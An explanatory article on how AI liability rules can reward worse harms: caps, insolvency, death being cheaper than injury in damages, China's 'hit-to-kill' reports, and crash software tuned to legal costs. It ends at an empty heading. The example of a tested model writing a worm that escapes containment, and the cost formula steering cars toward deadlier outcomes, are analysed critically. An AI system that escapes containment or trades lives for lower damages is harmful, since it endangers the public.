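# How badly designed AI liability rules could reward worse failures

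## How liability is meant to deter harm, and how it can fail

Tort law lets people sue for money when someone else wrongfully harms them. It compensates the injured and gives people and companies a financial reason to prevent harm, since those who cause less of it should pay less. Depending on the details of the rules, however, liability can encourage safety only weakly or even reward the more harmful choice. For example, a company may pay no more for a disaster than for a moderate accident, less if it never looked for the danger, or nothing if it switched its system off just before a crash. Economists and lawyers have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly for cars, medicines and pollution. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, as courts begin to hear suits over harm from AI models and legislators write liability rules for the companies that build the models (developers)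 and those that put them to use (deployers).

### What a claimant has to prove

Most tort liability is for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that the claimant must ordinarily prove. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty, as a motorist owes pedestrians reasonable care. Second, the defendant breached that duty, for instance by looking at a phone instead of the road. Third, the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law recognises. Courts readily accept injury and damaged property, but are more reluctant to accept purely financial losses such as lost revenue. Fourth, the breach caused the damage, which means the damage would not have happened without the breach and the link between them was not too remote or unforeseeable.

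*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes an AI case to which the four elements apply fairly directly. Researchers at a company test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. The machines' owners would argue that the company owed a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably put at risk, that its containment was inadequate, and that better containment would have prevented the damage. The elements are harder to apply in other cases. For example, if a thief uses a model to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

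Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in varying degrees to defective products. They have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. According to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is for now the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

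A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for the loss. If the defendant negligently destroyed $3,000 of property, the award is $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, which are harder to put a dollar value on. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish and deter.

### The standard model

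The economic theory of liability starts from a simple calculation, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out in its usual form. A company spends an amount x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes harm h. Society bears the cost of the care and the cost of the accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)·h.

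The company does the same sum with a different last term. Write D(h) for what it expects to pay once harm h has occurred: the award, multiplied by the chance that a court makes it pay. Under strict liability the company minimises

x + p(x)·D(h).

The company's expected liability is p(x)·D(h). If D(h) = h, the two expressions are identical, and a company that cares only about money chooses the level of care that is best for everyone.

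Suppose an accident would do $10 million of harm, and the company can choose among three levels of care. The last column shows its costs if it expects to pay only $2.5 million for the accident.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Care plus expected liability at $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
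| $250,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $350,000 | $275,000 |

Spending $100,000 is best for society. Spending $250,000 would be too much, because the last $150,000 prevents only $100,000 of expected harm. A company that must pay the full $10 million faces the costs in the fourth column, so it spends $100,000. If it must pay only $2.5 million, its costs are those in the last column, and it spends nothing.

A negligence rule leads to the same level of care in a different way. If courts treat $100,000 of spending as reasonable care, a company that spends it owes nothing, while one that spends less is liable for the harm. Even the reduced payment of $2.5 million then gives the company enough reason to take care, since $100,000 of care is cheaper than $125,000 of expected liability. Arlen (1998) explains in *Tort Damages* that liability jumps from zero to the whole award the moment care drops below the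 standard, so an award well short of the loss can still be enough. She adds that this advantage disappears if courts charge a negligent company only for the harm that proper care would have prevented.

Making companies pay too much also distorts their choices. A company that expects to pay two dollars for each dollar of harm will spend up to two dollars to prevent one dollar of harm, or will withdraw a useful product. In *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a primer for the US Congress, Beider and Elliott (2003) write that the incentive is right when each additional dollar of injury costs the injurer one additional dollar.

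### Under-deterrence, indifference and reversal

That condition can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Under-deterrence means that D(h) is too low everywhere, although it still rises with h. This usually happens because some injurers are never caught. Beider and Elliott imagine a maker of bolts whose defects go unrecognised in four out of five of the accidents they cause. The company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, so it takes too little care. The standard remedy is to multiply damages. Shavell shows that if injurers pay with probability q, an award of h/q brings the expected payment back to h. The bolt maker would therefore pay five times the harm in each case where the defect is recognised.

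Indifference means that D(h) stops rising past some point, so a larger harm costs the company nothing extra. A cap, which is a legal maximum on damages, has this effect for every harm above it. So does insolvency, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A multiplier does not help here, since the cap or the company's assets still limit what it pays.

In a reversal, the damages a company owes, D(h), fall as the harm, h, rises, so the company pays less when the outcome is worse. A rule or practice with this effect is called a damage asymmetry. The best-known candidate is the practice in some legal systems of awarding less for a death than for a severe injury.

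The difference between the three shows in a choice between a limited and a wide release of an AI system. Either release carries a 1% chance of a serious failure, which would do $100 million of harm after a limited release and $500 million after a wide one. The wide release therefore adds $4 million of expected harm and is worthwhile for society only if it brings more than $4 million in extra benefit. For simplicity, this example treats extra benefit as equal to extra profit.

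| What the company pays | Expected liability, limited release | Expected liability, wide release | Extra profit that makes the wide release attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harm | $1 million | $5 million | More than $4 million |
| Half the harm (under-deterrence) | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | More than $2 million |
| $100 million in either case (indifference) | $1 million | $1 million | Any at all |
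| $100 million for the smaller harm, $60 million for the larger (reversal) | $1 million | $0.6 million | None; attractive even at almost $0.4 million less profit |

Now suppose the wide release earns $1 million more. A company that pays half the harm still turns it down. It takes too little care in general, but it still has a reason to prefer the smaller disaster. A company facing the flat payment accepts, gaining $1 million while adding $4 million to the expected harm to others. In general, a company prefers the worse option whenever the extra profit exceeds the increase in its expected payment, p·[D(larger harm) − D(smaller harm)]. Under a flat payment that increase is zero, so any extra profit is enough. Greater harm and greater profit will often go together, because releasing a system faster, or to more people, tends to raise both.

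Ramakrishnan gives a catastrophic example of the same problem. A developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability it stands to lose everything it owns in either case, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

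Economists who study criminal penalties use the term marginal deterrence for discouraging people from committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". He proposed that the expected penalty rise with the expected gain, so that no one profits by moving up to a larger offence. Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that penalties also influence which harmful act people commit when the law fails to deter them altogether, and that this can justify a steeper scale. This result assumes that every act carries the same chance of being caught. If the authorities can set their enforcement effort separately for each act, equal penalties are best, so judging a flat scale of payments requires knowing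 how the chance of paying varies between acts.

Some evidence suggests that offenders respond to how steeply sanctions rise with the severity of the crime. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) combined sentence lengths for a representative sample of US inmates with data on the states' maximum punishments and monitoring costs over 50 years. Steeper sanctions went together with less severe crimes, but this is only an association, and it concerns people facing prison. A company with lawyers and accountants might respond more strongly to a schedule of payments, but the study does not test that.

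A flat payment also does not weaken deterrence when the company cannot influence how bad an accident will be. A driver, for example, cannot know how much the pedestrian ahead earns. Visscher (2008) points out in *Tort Damages* that in such cases courts need only assess losses correctly on average, because a more exact figure after the accident could not have changed anyone's behaviour before it. When precautions do affect severity, a company facing a flat payment still gains by making accidents rarer, but it gains nothing from measures that only make them smaller, such as limiting the number of first users or keeping a means of stopping the system quickly. Indifference and reversal are therefore serious problems for AI to the extent that developers and deployers can choose between smaller and larger failures.

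### When the payment depends on something other than the harm

So far D has depended only on h, but in practice the payment also depends on other facts, some of which a company can change without making anyone safer. A later chapter of Beider and Elliott's primer, which Justia reproduces, explains that if injurers paid for all the harm they caused and no other harm, they could reduce their liability only by reducing the risk. When courts make errors, injurers can also reduce their liability by influencing those errors. The standard example is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests of little value to protect themselves from suits.

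One such fact is what the company knew. Suppose that testing a system would uncover a flaw and cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. The test prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. But it also leaves records. Suppose claimants would win 40% of the time without those records and every time with them. The company's expected liability is then $80,000 if it doesn't test (2% × 40% × $10 million) and $100,000 if it does (1% × $10 million). Testing halves the risk but adds $20,000 to the company's expected liability, on top of the cost of the test. The chapter on Justia mentions that a firm might avoid safety research for fear of a paper trail. Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and considers this especially troubling because society depends on the developers themselves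 to find them. Both are arguments from incentives, and the calculation above shows only that the incentive can exist.

Liability can also depend on whether the system was still running when the accident happened. For example, an automated system in an emergency might have a 10% chance of a $10 million accident if it keeps control, and the company would pay in full. If it hands control to an unprepared human, the chance doubles to 20%, but the human takes most of the blame and the company pays in only one case out of four. Keeping control costs the company $1 million in expected liability, while handing over costs it $500,000. A designer who looked only at those two figures would build a system that hands over control in an emergency, even though this makes an accident twice as likely.

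Both problems can arise even when the award matches the size of the harm. In both examples, a defendant that loses pays exactly $10 million, but the chance of losing varies. Raising all awards by the same proportion would not help, because the less safe choice would still be cheaper.

### What else deters companies

Damages are one of several pressures on companies, and their effect is hard to measure. Beider and Elliott found that data on how liability changes the care companies take generally do not exist. The best study available to them compared the 46 US states that allowed punitive damages with the four that did not, and found no sign of fewer environmental or safety torts in the states that allowed them. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only four states for comparison and punitive damages are rare. Whether damages deter harm matters because tort law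 is an expensive way to compensate people. Claimants received only about 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on tort cases, so the case for tort law has to rest largely on deterrence or fairness.

The damage that litigation does to a company's reputation may deter it more than the money it has to pay, as several empirical studies cited by Ramakrishnan found. Customers who can see a risk will also pay less for the product, although this does not protect strangers whom the product injures. Regulators can require precautions before any harm occurs and fine companies that omit them, but they often know less than the company about the risk and the cost of reducing it. Criminal law can reach individuals, and Shavell notes that someone with too few assets to fear a judgment may still fear prison.

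These pressures can offset a badly designed payment rule if they grow with the harm. In the example of the two releases, the company under the flat rule gained $1 million by choosing the wide release, at a 1% chance of disaster. It would reject that release if the larger disaster cost it over $100 million more than the smaller one in lost customers, fines and other penalties. Under the reversed rule, that difference would have to exceed $140 million.

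## Why causing a death can cost less than causing an injury

The gap between damages for death and injury goes back at least to the early nineteenth century, when a defendant in England or the United States had to pay for injuring someone but owed nothing for killing them. Later reforms gave bereaved families a claim, but in most American states that claim still doesn't cover the victim's own loss of the rest of their life.

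### How courts came to measure a death by the survivors' losses

In *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), the English judge Lord Ellenborough said that in a civil court a death "could not be complained of as an injury". He gave no reasons and cited no authority, as McClurg recounts in *It's a Wonderful Life* (1990), but American courts repeated his remark in hundreds of decisions. Lawyers usually explain the remark by an old doctrine under which an offence against the Crown displaced any private claim arising from the same act, but that doctrine never barred civil suits in the United States.

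In 1846 Parliament passed Lord Campbell's Act, which let the immediate family sue for a wrongful death. Every American state adopted some version of it. Under the Act, juries were to award whatever they thought "proportioned to the injury", but courts in both countries read it as covering only the survivors' financial losses. Under this reading, called the pecuniary loss rule, damages for a death cover the money and services the dead person would have given the family.

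American law now allows two kinds of claim after a fatal accident. A wrongful death claim compensates the survivors for what they lost. A survival claim belongs to the victim's estate and covers losses between the injury and the death, such as medical bills, missed wages and pain. If the victim dies instantly, the survival claim is worth little or nothing.

States also differ in whose loss they measure in a wrongful death claim. Most measure the survivors' loss, which is roughly the victim's expected earnings minus what the victim would have spent on themselves. A minority measure the estate's loss, which is the wealth the victim would have built up over a full life. The two measures often give similar results for a parent who supports a family, but they can differ greatly for a child. A child supports nobody, and raising one costs more than the child's help around the house is worth. Nebraska's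 highest court observed in 1973 that the survivors' measure, taken literally, gives the average child a negative value.

Legislatures and courts have softened the rule. By 1990 most states let survivors recover for lost companionship, and a growing minority let them recover for grief. But in *Dollars and Death* (2004), Posner and Sunstein counted only five states that allowed damages for the victim's own lost enjoyment of life: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Elsewhere, if someone with no income, spouse or dependants dies without pain, their estate would ordinarily receive only funeral expenses.

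Most states compensate surviving victims for activities they can no longer enjoy, and McClurg lists cases about skiing, painting, cheerleading and basketball. A person who can never ski again because of an injury can therefore recover damages for that loss, but if the same person dies, the damages don't include it.

### One accident with two outcomes

A hypothetical 40-year-old woman earns $50,000 a year, spends $20,000 of it on herself and uses the other $30,000 to support her husband and child. Without an accident, she would work for another 25 years. The table compares what a defendant might owe if an accident kills her at once and if she survives but needs care for the remaining 35 years of her life. It also shows the award for the death of a woman with the same job but no dependants, in a state that measures the loss to survivors. The figures are invented and ignore interest and taxes.

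| | Killed, with a family | Killed, no dependants | Survives, needs lifelong care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost support or earnings | $750,000 | $0 | $1,250,000 |
| Funeral or medical costs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Care at $80,000 a year | $0 | $0 | $2,800,000 |
| Lost companionship, or pain and lost enjoyment | $300,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $1,060,000 | $10,000 | $5,450,000 |

More than half of the survivor's award pays for care. That money meets a real need, so the award for the injury is not too high. The awards in the first two columns are too low because they include nothing for the life itself. If the court added $6 million for that, close to the figure American regulators use, both deaths would cost the defendant more than the injury.

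Now suppose that a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a user with a family, and that a guard would turn the fatal accident into the disabling one. Under strict liability, the maker's expected liability is $1,060 per machine without the guard and $5,450 with it. Even if the guard cost nothing, adding it would leave the maker $4,390 worse off per machine. A negligence rule can prevent this result if courts treat the guard as part of reasonable care. The problem is therefore most serious when the maker expects to pay with or without the guard.

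### What courts actually award

Real awards often depart from the formal rule. In a random sample of cases from 2001 in the 75 largest American counties, Posner and Sunstein found that the median award for a death was $961,000, while a few very large verdicts pulled the mean up to about $3.8 million. Defendants often pay less than the verdict. In one study of million-dollar awards that Posner and Sunstein cite, claimants received about 57% of what the jury awarded.

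Similar deaths can also lead to very different awards. Posner and Sunstein list $7.5 million for a nine-month-old who died through malpractice in Ohio and $276,000 for a nine-year-old in Texas. They also list $10,000 for a 77-year-old killed in New York and $1.75 million for an 81-year-old in Washington, D.C. Posner and Sunstein chose these cases to show the range, so the list is not representative. Juries have wide discretion and little guidance, and courts sometimes use fictions, such as assigning a high value to a child's housework, to reach a sum that seems reasonable.

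In the great majority of accidents, injuring the victim costs a defendant far less than killing them would. A 1991 study by Hensler and colleagues, which Arlen summarises, found that the median liability payment to accident victims was $2,500 and the mean was $11,173.

The exceptions are permanent injuries that require years of care. At the $80,000 a year assumed above, the cost of care alone exceeds the median award for a death within about 12 years. Awards for pain add to the difference. Arlen reports that pain and suffering awards in product liability cases averaged $200,000 for brain damage and paraplegia, in 1990 dollars. In cases where the victim suffered before dying, the average award for that suffering was $83,700, in 1987 dollars. Injuring a young person who then needs constant care will therefore probably cost a defendant more than causing a typical death. Injuring an elderly person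 with few years left may not, and causing the death of a high earner with a large family can cost more than either injury. These figures come from different years and different kinds of cases, so they suggest when a death costs less than an injury, but not how often that happens.

### When the standard of care counts a life and the damages do not

The pecuniary loss rule causes a further problem under negligence. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the probability of that harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) argues that courts should use the same L to set the standard of care and to award damages, and he calls any departure from this a misalignment.

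Wrongful death is one of Porat's examples. The law requires the most care when lives are at stake, but the damages for a death usually don't include the value of the lost life. Porat quotes a standard treatise as saying that it is often "cheaper for the defendant to kill the plaintiff than to injure him".

Suppose a precaution costs $3,000 and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the woman with a family. If a court values her life at $6 million, the precaution prevents at least $6,000 of expected harm, and a company that omits it is negligent. But the company's expected liability for omitting it is only $1,060. The company saves $1,940 on average by omitting the precaution and paying any damages, so this award is too low to deter it even under a negligence rule.

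Porat's main example concerns income. Courts expect a driver to take the same care in a rich neighbourhood as in a poor one, but they award more for injuring a high earner, who loses more wages. Suppose the expected harm is 15 in the rich neighbourhood and 5 in the poor one, and courts require every driver to spend 10 on care. Drivers will spend 10 in the rich neighbourhood to avoid liability. In the poor neighbourhood they will spend no more than 5, because they expect to pay only 5 in damages if they are negligent. This matters most when injurers know whom they are endangering, as employers, doctors and polluters often do. Damages that depend on income can lead companies to shift a risk from richer people to poorer ones.

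Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar, replies to Porat that misalignment is the normal principle of tort law and that punitive damages and criminal liability can make up the difference. Porat answers that courts do not routinely impose either in such cases. He accepts that death raises a special difficulty, because the main victim can neither sue nor receive the money. He notes that some jurisdictions reduce the misalignment by awarding the estate the income from the "lost years", or by compensating survivors for the loss of the life itself.

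### Proposals to pay for the lost life

McClurg proposes that courts award damages for the value of the life to the person who lost it, as well as for the family's losses. He responds to the standard objections that money cannot compensate a dead person and that any figure would be speculative.

The first objection is a good one if damages are meant only to compensate. It has less force if they are also meant to deter, because the defendant pays no matter who receives the money. O'Connor (1990) defends these damages on this ground, arguing that the lost life may be the largest harm a negligent defendant causes.

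Economists answer the second objection with the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want $600 more to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $6 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million. The figure measures only how people trade money against small risks. No worker has agreed to die for $6 million, and most people would not accept certain death for any amount of money.

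Posner and Sunstein found that in the early 2000s US agencies mostly valued a life at $5 million to $6.5 million, while the median tort award for a death was under $1 million. They want courts to count the victim's own loss as well as the losses of dependants, and to adjust the amount to the individual, whereas agencies use one figure for everyone. Posner and Sunstein estimate that this would at least double average damages for wrongful death.

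Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, would derive damages for a death from the precautions reasonable people take. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to cut the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the damages should be $100 divided by 1/10,000, or $1 million. The arithmetic is the same as for the wage studies, but it starts from the reasonable person, a standard courts already use in negligence cases. The $1 million is only an illustration. Cooter thinks real figures would be several times the average award for a death in an American car accident.

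The treatment of children would change the most. *Dead Children* (Williams, 2016) reviews studies from the United States, Sweden, the Philippines and Bangladesh in which people were willing to spend about twice as much to protect a child as to protect an equally vulnerable adult. Williams concludes that damages for child victims should be about twice those for adults. Current law tends to award less for children than for adults. Because a child's death causes little financial loss, caps on pain-and-suffering awards widen the gap.

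To make death cost more than disability in the earlier example, a court would have to add more than $4.39 million to the award for the death of the woman with a family, and more than $5.44 million for the woman without dependants, so adding $6 million would be enough in both cases. Adding $1 million would improve deterrence, but killing either woman would still cost less than disabling her.

Critics of these proposals point out that damages also work as a kind of insurance, which people pay for through higher prices. Arlen explains that someone without heirs would not buy life insurance, because money is worthless to them after death. The amount needed to deter injurers properly can therefore be much larger than the amount potential victims would want their estates to receive. One solution is for the defendant to pay the full amount, with the family receiving only the insurance part and the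 state taking the rest. Some scholars doubt that this would work, because most cases settle and the parties could agree privately to avoid the state's share.

Viscusi and Hersch, in *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages*, also want to keep the value of a statistical life out of compensatory damages. Courts would use it only when the defendant's conduct already justifies punitive damages, which they would set high enough to raise total damages to the level needed for deterrence. Awards would not change for deaths caused by ordinary carelessness, or by a careful defendant under strict liability.

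Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, agrees that the law deters deadly activities too little, but thinks the value of a statistical life is the wrong measure because it converts lost happiness into money according to the victim's wealth. Rich people usually demand more money than poor people to accept the same risk, so a defendant would pay more for a rich victim's death than for a poor victim's, even if both lost equally happy lives. Pressman would convert the loss according to the injurer's wealth, so that the injurer loses as much happiness by paying as the victim lost by dying. If a dollar matters four times as much to a poor injurer as to a rich one, the rich injurer would pay roughly four times as much for the same death.

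This would remove the incentive to endanger poorer people. But two injurers who create the same risk would then spend different amounts on reducing it, which conflicts with the goal used in the standard model, preventing harm at the lowest total cost. The idea is also harder to apply to a company, which has no happiness of its own, so a court would have to decide whether to consider the wealth of its shareholders, managers or someone else.

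### China's compensation rules and the "hit-to-kill" reports

If a death costs less than an injury, someone who has injured a person might kill them to pay less. Journalists have reported that drivers in China deliberately killed pedestrians they had already hit, and there is a Chinese saying that it is "better to hit to kill than to hit and injure". *Deadlier Road Accidents?* (Aney and Ho, 2018) cites a 2015 Slate article that described security-camera footage of drivers going back and forth over their victims. According to the article, compensation for a death was typically $30,000 to $50,000, while lifelong care for a disabled survivor could cost millions.

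The compensation rules that took effect in May 2004 did create such a difference. Write A for the average annual income per person in the area. For a victim under 60, the basic payments were:

- for a death, 20 × A;
- for a disability, 20 × A × B, where B runs from 10% to 100% with the severity of the disability.

The basic payment for total disability was therefore the same as for death, and in both cases the driver also owed living expenses for the victim's dependants. A death added funeral costs of half a year's average income, while a disabling injury added medical bills, wages lost before the diagnosis and up to 20 years of nursing.

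Suppose A is 10,000 yuan, medical treatment costs 100,000 yuan and nursing costs 15,000 yuan a year. Excluding compensation for dependants and lost wages, a death costs 205,000 yuan and a total disability 600,000. When the driver was at fault, compulsory insurance paid only up to 50,000 yuan for a death and 8,000 yuan for medical expenses.

China's first national road safety law took effect in the same month. It introduced penalty points, banned driving after drinking, made liability insurance compulsory and generally held drivers responsible for collisions with pedestrians. Aney and Ho studied the law's effects using annual data for 2000 to 2007 from every mainland province except Tibet. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in road accidents with the change in fires, which the law did not affect. Local attitudes to safety and pressure on officials to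 reduce deaths should affect both, so subtracting the change in fires helps to isolate the law's effect.

In Aney and Ho's basic estimate, the reform reduced road accidents by 47%, deaths by 8.8% and injuries by 18%. Because accidents fell much more than deaths, deaths per accident rose by 57%, from about 18 per 100 accidents. Aney and Ho give three reasons to doubt that this rise came from more drivers killing the people they hit, although that might produce the same pattern.

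- Killing injured victims should reduce the number of injuries per accident, but that number rose by 45%.
- The incentive to kill should be stronger where health care is expensive. Deaths per accident did not rise more in provinces with above-average health care prices, and some of the estimates suggest that they rose less.
- The victims in the reports were mostly pedestrians, but deaths per accident showed no clear change in accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists. They rose sharply in accidents involving motor vehicles.

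They suggest that careful drivers may have responded more strongly to the new law than reckless ones. For example, suppose careful drivers cause 80 accidents a year, of which 5% are fatal, and reckless drivers cause 20, of which 50% are fatal. Together they cause 14 deaths in 100 accidents. If the law cuts the careful drivers' accidents to 40 and the reckless drivers' to 18, there are 11 deaths in 58 accidents. Fewer people die, but deaths per accident rise from 14% to 19%, although no one has become more dangerous. Changes in who drives, or in which accidents people report, could also have contributed.

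The study makes it unlikely that deliberate killing caused the large rise in deaths per accident, but it cannot rule out that some drivers killed to pay less compensation. Chinese police recorded about 100,000 road deaths a year in this period, so even 1,000 deliberate killings a year would have been only 1% of the total, too few to stand out in provincial figures. The traffic law and the compensation rules also took effect together, so the study can estimate only their combined effect. And if a death already cost drivers less than an injury before 2004, they may have had the same incentive throughout, which a comparison of the years before and after would miss.

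Each of the three tests has weaknesses too. A rise in injuries per accident for other reasons could have hidden a small number of killings. Provinces with expensive health care may also have better hospitals, which would lower deaths per accident there, although Aney and Ho control for hospital beds and medical staff. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are national totals, so that test relies on trends over only eight years.

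The Chinese case is also an extreme test of whether damages change behaviour. A driver who runs over an injured person again commits murder and has only moments to decide. Unlike an algorithm that weighs damages, the driver may not know the compensation rules. A company that leaves out a guard decides in advance, can ask its lawyers what each outcome would cost and may face no criminal charge. Aney and Ho studied drivers, so their results don't show how companies make that choice.

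## Machines designed around the cost of being sued

The engineers who program a self-driving car decide how it should react in an emergency long before any accident, whereas a human driver decides in the moment. Every copy of the car follows the same rule. If a death costs the company less than an injury, a small change to the software could save the company a lot of money while causing many deaths.

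Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that companies will design robots around legal costs. Philosophers and engineers were then debating which moral rules to build into self-driving cars. They often used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Casey compares a profit-maximising company to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to avoid paying money or going to jail. He thinks such a company will reduce only the harm that courts will make it pay for.

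In Casey's main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car cannot stop in time and must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury, and one victim costs less than five, so the car swerves. Under contributory negligence, an old rule that gives nothing to victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, the passenger can still claim but the teenagers cannot, so hitting the teenagers is the cheapest choice.

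Only a few American jurisdictions still apply that rule. Most reduce a careless victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault, and many of these award nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame. Suppose each injury is worth $1 million and the teenagers were 60% at fault. If courts only reduce the damages, hitting the teenagers costs $2 million and swerving costs $1 million. If courts also refuse damages to anyone more than half at fault, hitting the teenagers costs nothing. Casey's example therefore still applies in many states.

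*Crashing into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016) considers similar cases for crash-optimisation software, which decides what a car should hit once a crash is unavoidable. In one case, the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so software that minimises injuries would steer towards the rider who took more care. But if that rider would probably survive with brain damage and the other would probably die at once, the death might cost the company less, so software that minimises legal costs could steer towards the rider without a helmet. The car cannot tell whether either rider has dependants, but its designers could use the average award for each kind of accident.

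### A formula that includes legal costs

Noah Goodall, a robotics researcher whom Casey quotes, describes automated vehicles that multiply the value of each possible outcome by its likelihood and add up the results. A company that cared only about money could do the same with its own costs. For each action *a* open to the car, the software would calculate

C(a) = B(a) + Σ P(o | a) · [D(o) + R(o)]

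and choose the action with the lowest total. B(a) is the ordinary cost of the action, such as damage to the car. The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of each one. D(o) is what the company expects to pay in compensatory damages, and R(o) is everything else the outcome costs it, including punitive damages, fines and lost sales. Software that minimised the cost to society would use the harm itself in place of D(o) + R(o).

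Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car can either brake in its lane or brake and swerve. The table uses the invented awards from the earlier example of the woman with a family, which were $1.06 million if she died and $5.45 million if she survived with a disability. Expected harm also includes $6 million for a lost life. To keep the example simple, B and R are zero.

| | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
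|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing the pedestrian | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of disabling the pedestrian | 10% | 30% |
| Expected harm | $2.66 million | $1.99 million |
| Expected damages | $0.86 million | $1.69 million |

Swerving makes a death much less likely than braking in lane does and slightly reduces the total chance of a serious casualty, but it costs the company almost twice as much. If the company's cars faced this emergency 100 times, braking in lane would cause 25 more deaths and 20 fewer disabling injuries, and save the company $82.5 million. The company would prefer to swerve only if other costs, such as punitive damages or lost sales, were at least $3.3 million higher for each death than for each disabling injury.

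There is no public evidence that any carmaker uses such a formula. Casey's real example is Tesla, which limited the speed of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to roughly the posted limit. This shows that engineers follow clear legal rules, but not that they trade one victim against another.

Legal costs could also influence a design less directly. A company with a long list of known faults might first fix the ones that lead to the most expensive claims. Faults that kill people without dependants would then stay near the bottom of the list, even if no engineer ever compared a death with an injury. This kind of prioritizing seems more likely than an explicit formula, and it would be harder to prove in court.

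### Records, buyers and regulators

Drivers who react in an emergency leave little record of why they did so, but a company developing driving software produces specifications, test results and emails that claimants can demand in a lawsuit. If these showed that the company chose the deadlier option to save money, a jury could award punitive damages.

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. A crash in 1972 killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a California jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. In the popular account, Ford had calculated that compensating burn victims would cost less than spending $11 per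 car on a safer design.

Gary Schwartz, a tort scholar, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). A Ford document did compare $137 million for safer fuel systems with $49.5 million for deaths, injuries and burned vehicles. But Ford prepared it for the federal safety regulator, and it covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, in vehicles across the industry. It valued a death at about $200,000, which was the regulator's estimate of the cost to society, not a forecast of damages. The jury never saw the document, although it saw evidence that Ford had learned from crash tests of the danger and put off inexpensive improvements.

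The Pinto case therefore shows that a jury may punish a company heavily for saving money at the expense of safety, not that a company designed a car around expected damages. Ford also had to pay punitive damages for Grimshaw's injuries but not for Gray's death. Gray's family received about $560,000, less than a quarter of Grimshaw's compensatory damages, and an appeal court held that California's wrongful death law gave them no right to punitive damages.

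Limits on punitive damages can preserve the gap too. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law centre, explains in a court brief supporting Tesla. In the swerving example, the cap allows punitive damages of up to $3.18 million for the death and $16.35 million for the disability. Even if courts awarded the maximum for every death and no punitive damages for any injury, braking in lane would still be slightly cheaper. Florida allows more when a company knowingly did something unreasonably dangerous solely for unreasonable financial gain. A document showing that the company traded lives for money might prove this.

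Customers and the press may react as well. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive suggested that the company's future self-driving cars would save their occupants even at the expense of pedestrians. After an outcry, the company said within days that he had been misquoted and that it wanted the highest possible safety for all road users. But buyers mostly think about their own safety, so pressure from customers will do less to protect pedestrians than passengers. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but preferred to buy cars that would protect the passenger.

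Regulators can forbid such designs directly. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and forbids them from valuing people differently based on personal characteristics. Software that accepted more deaths to reduce the damages paid for injuries would probably break that law.

Casey writes in a footnote that media backlash, insurance and legal uncertainty would complicate a company's calculations without making its robots any more ethical. They may not improve the company's motives, but they could still change its choices. In the swerving example, a company that cares only about money makes the safer choice once these other costs of a death are high enough.

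### How judges treat a machine driver

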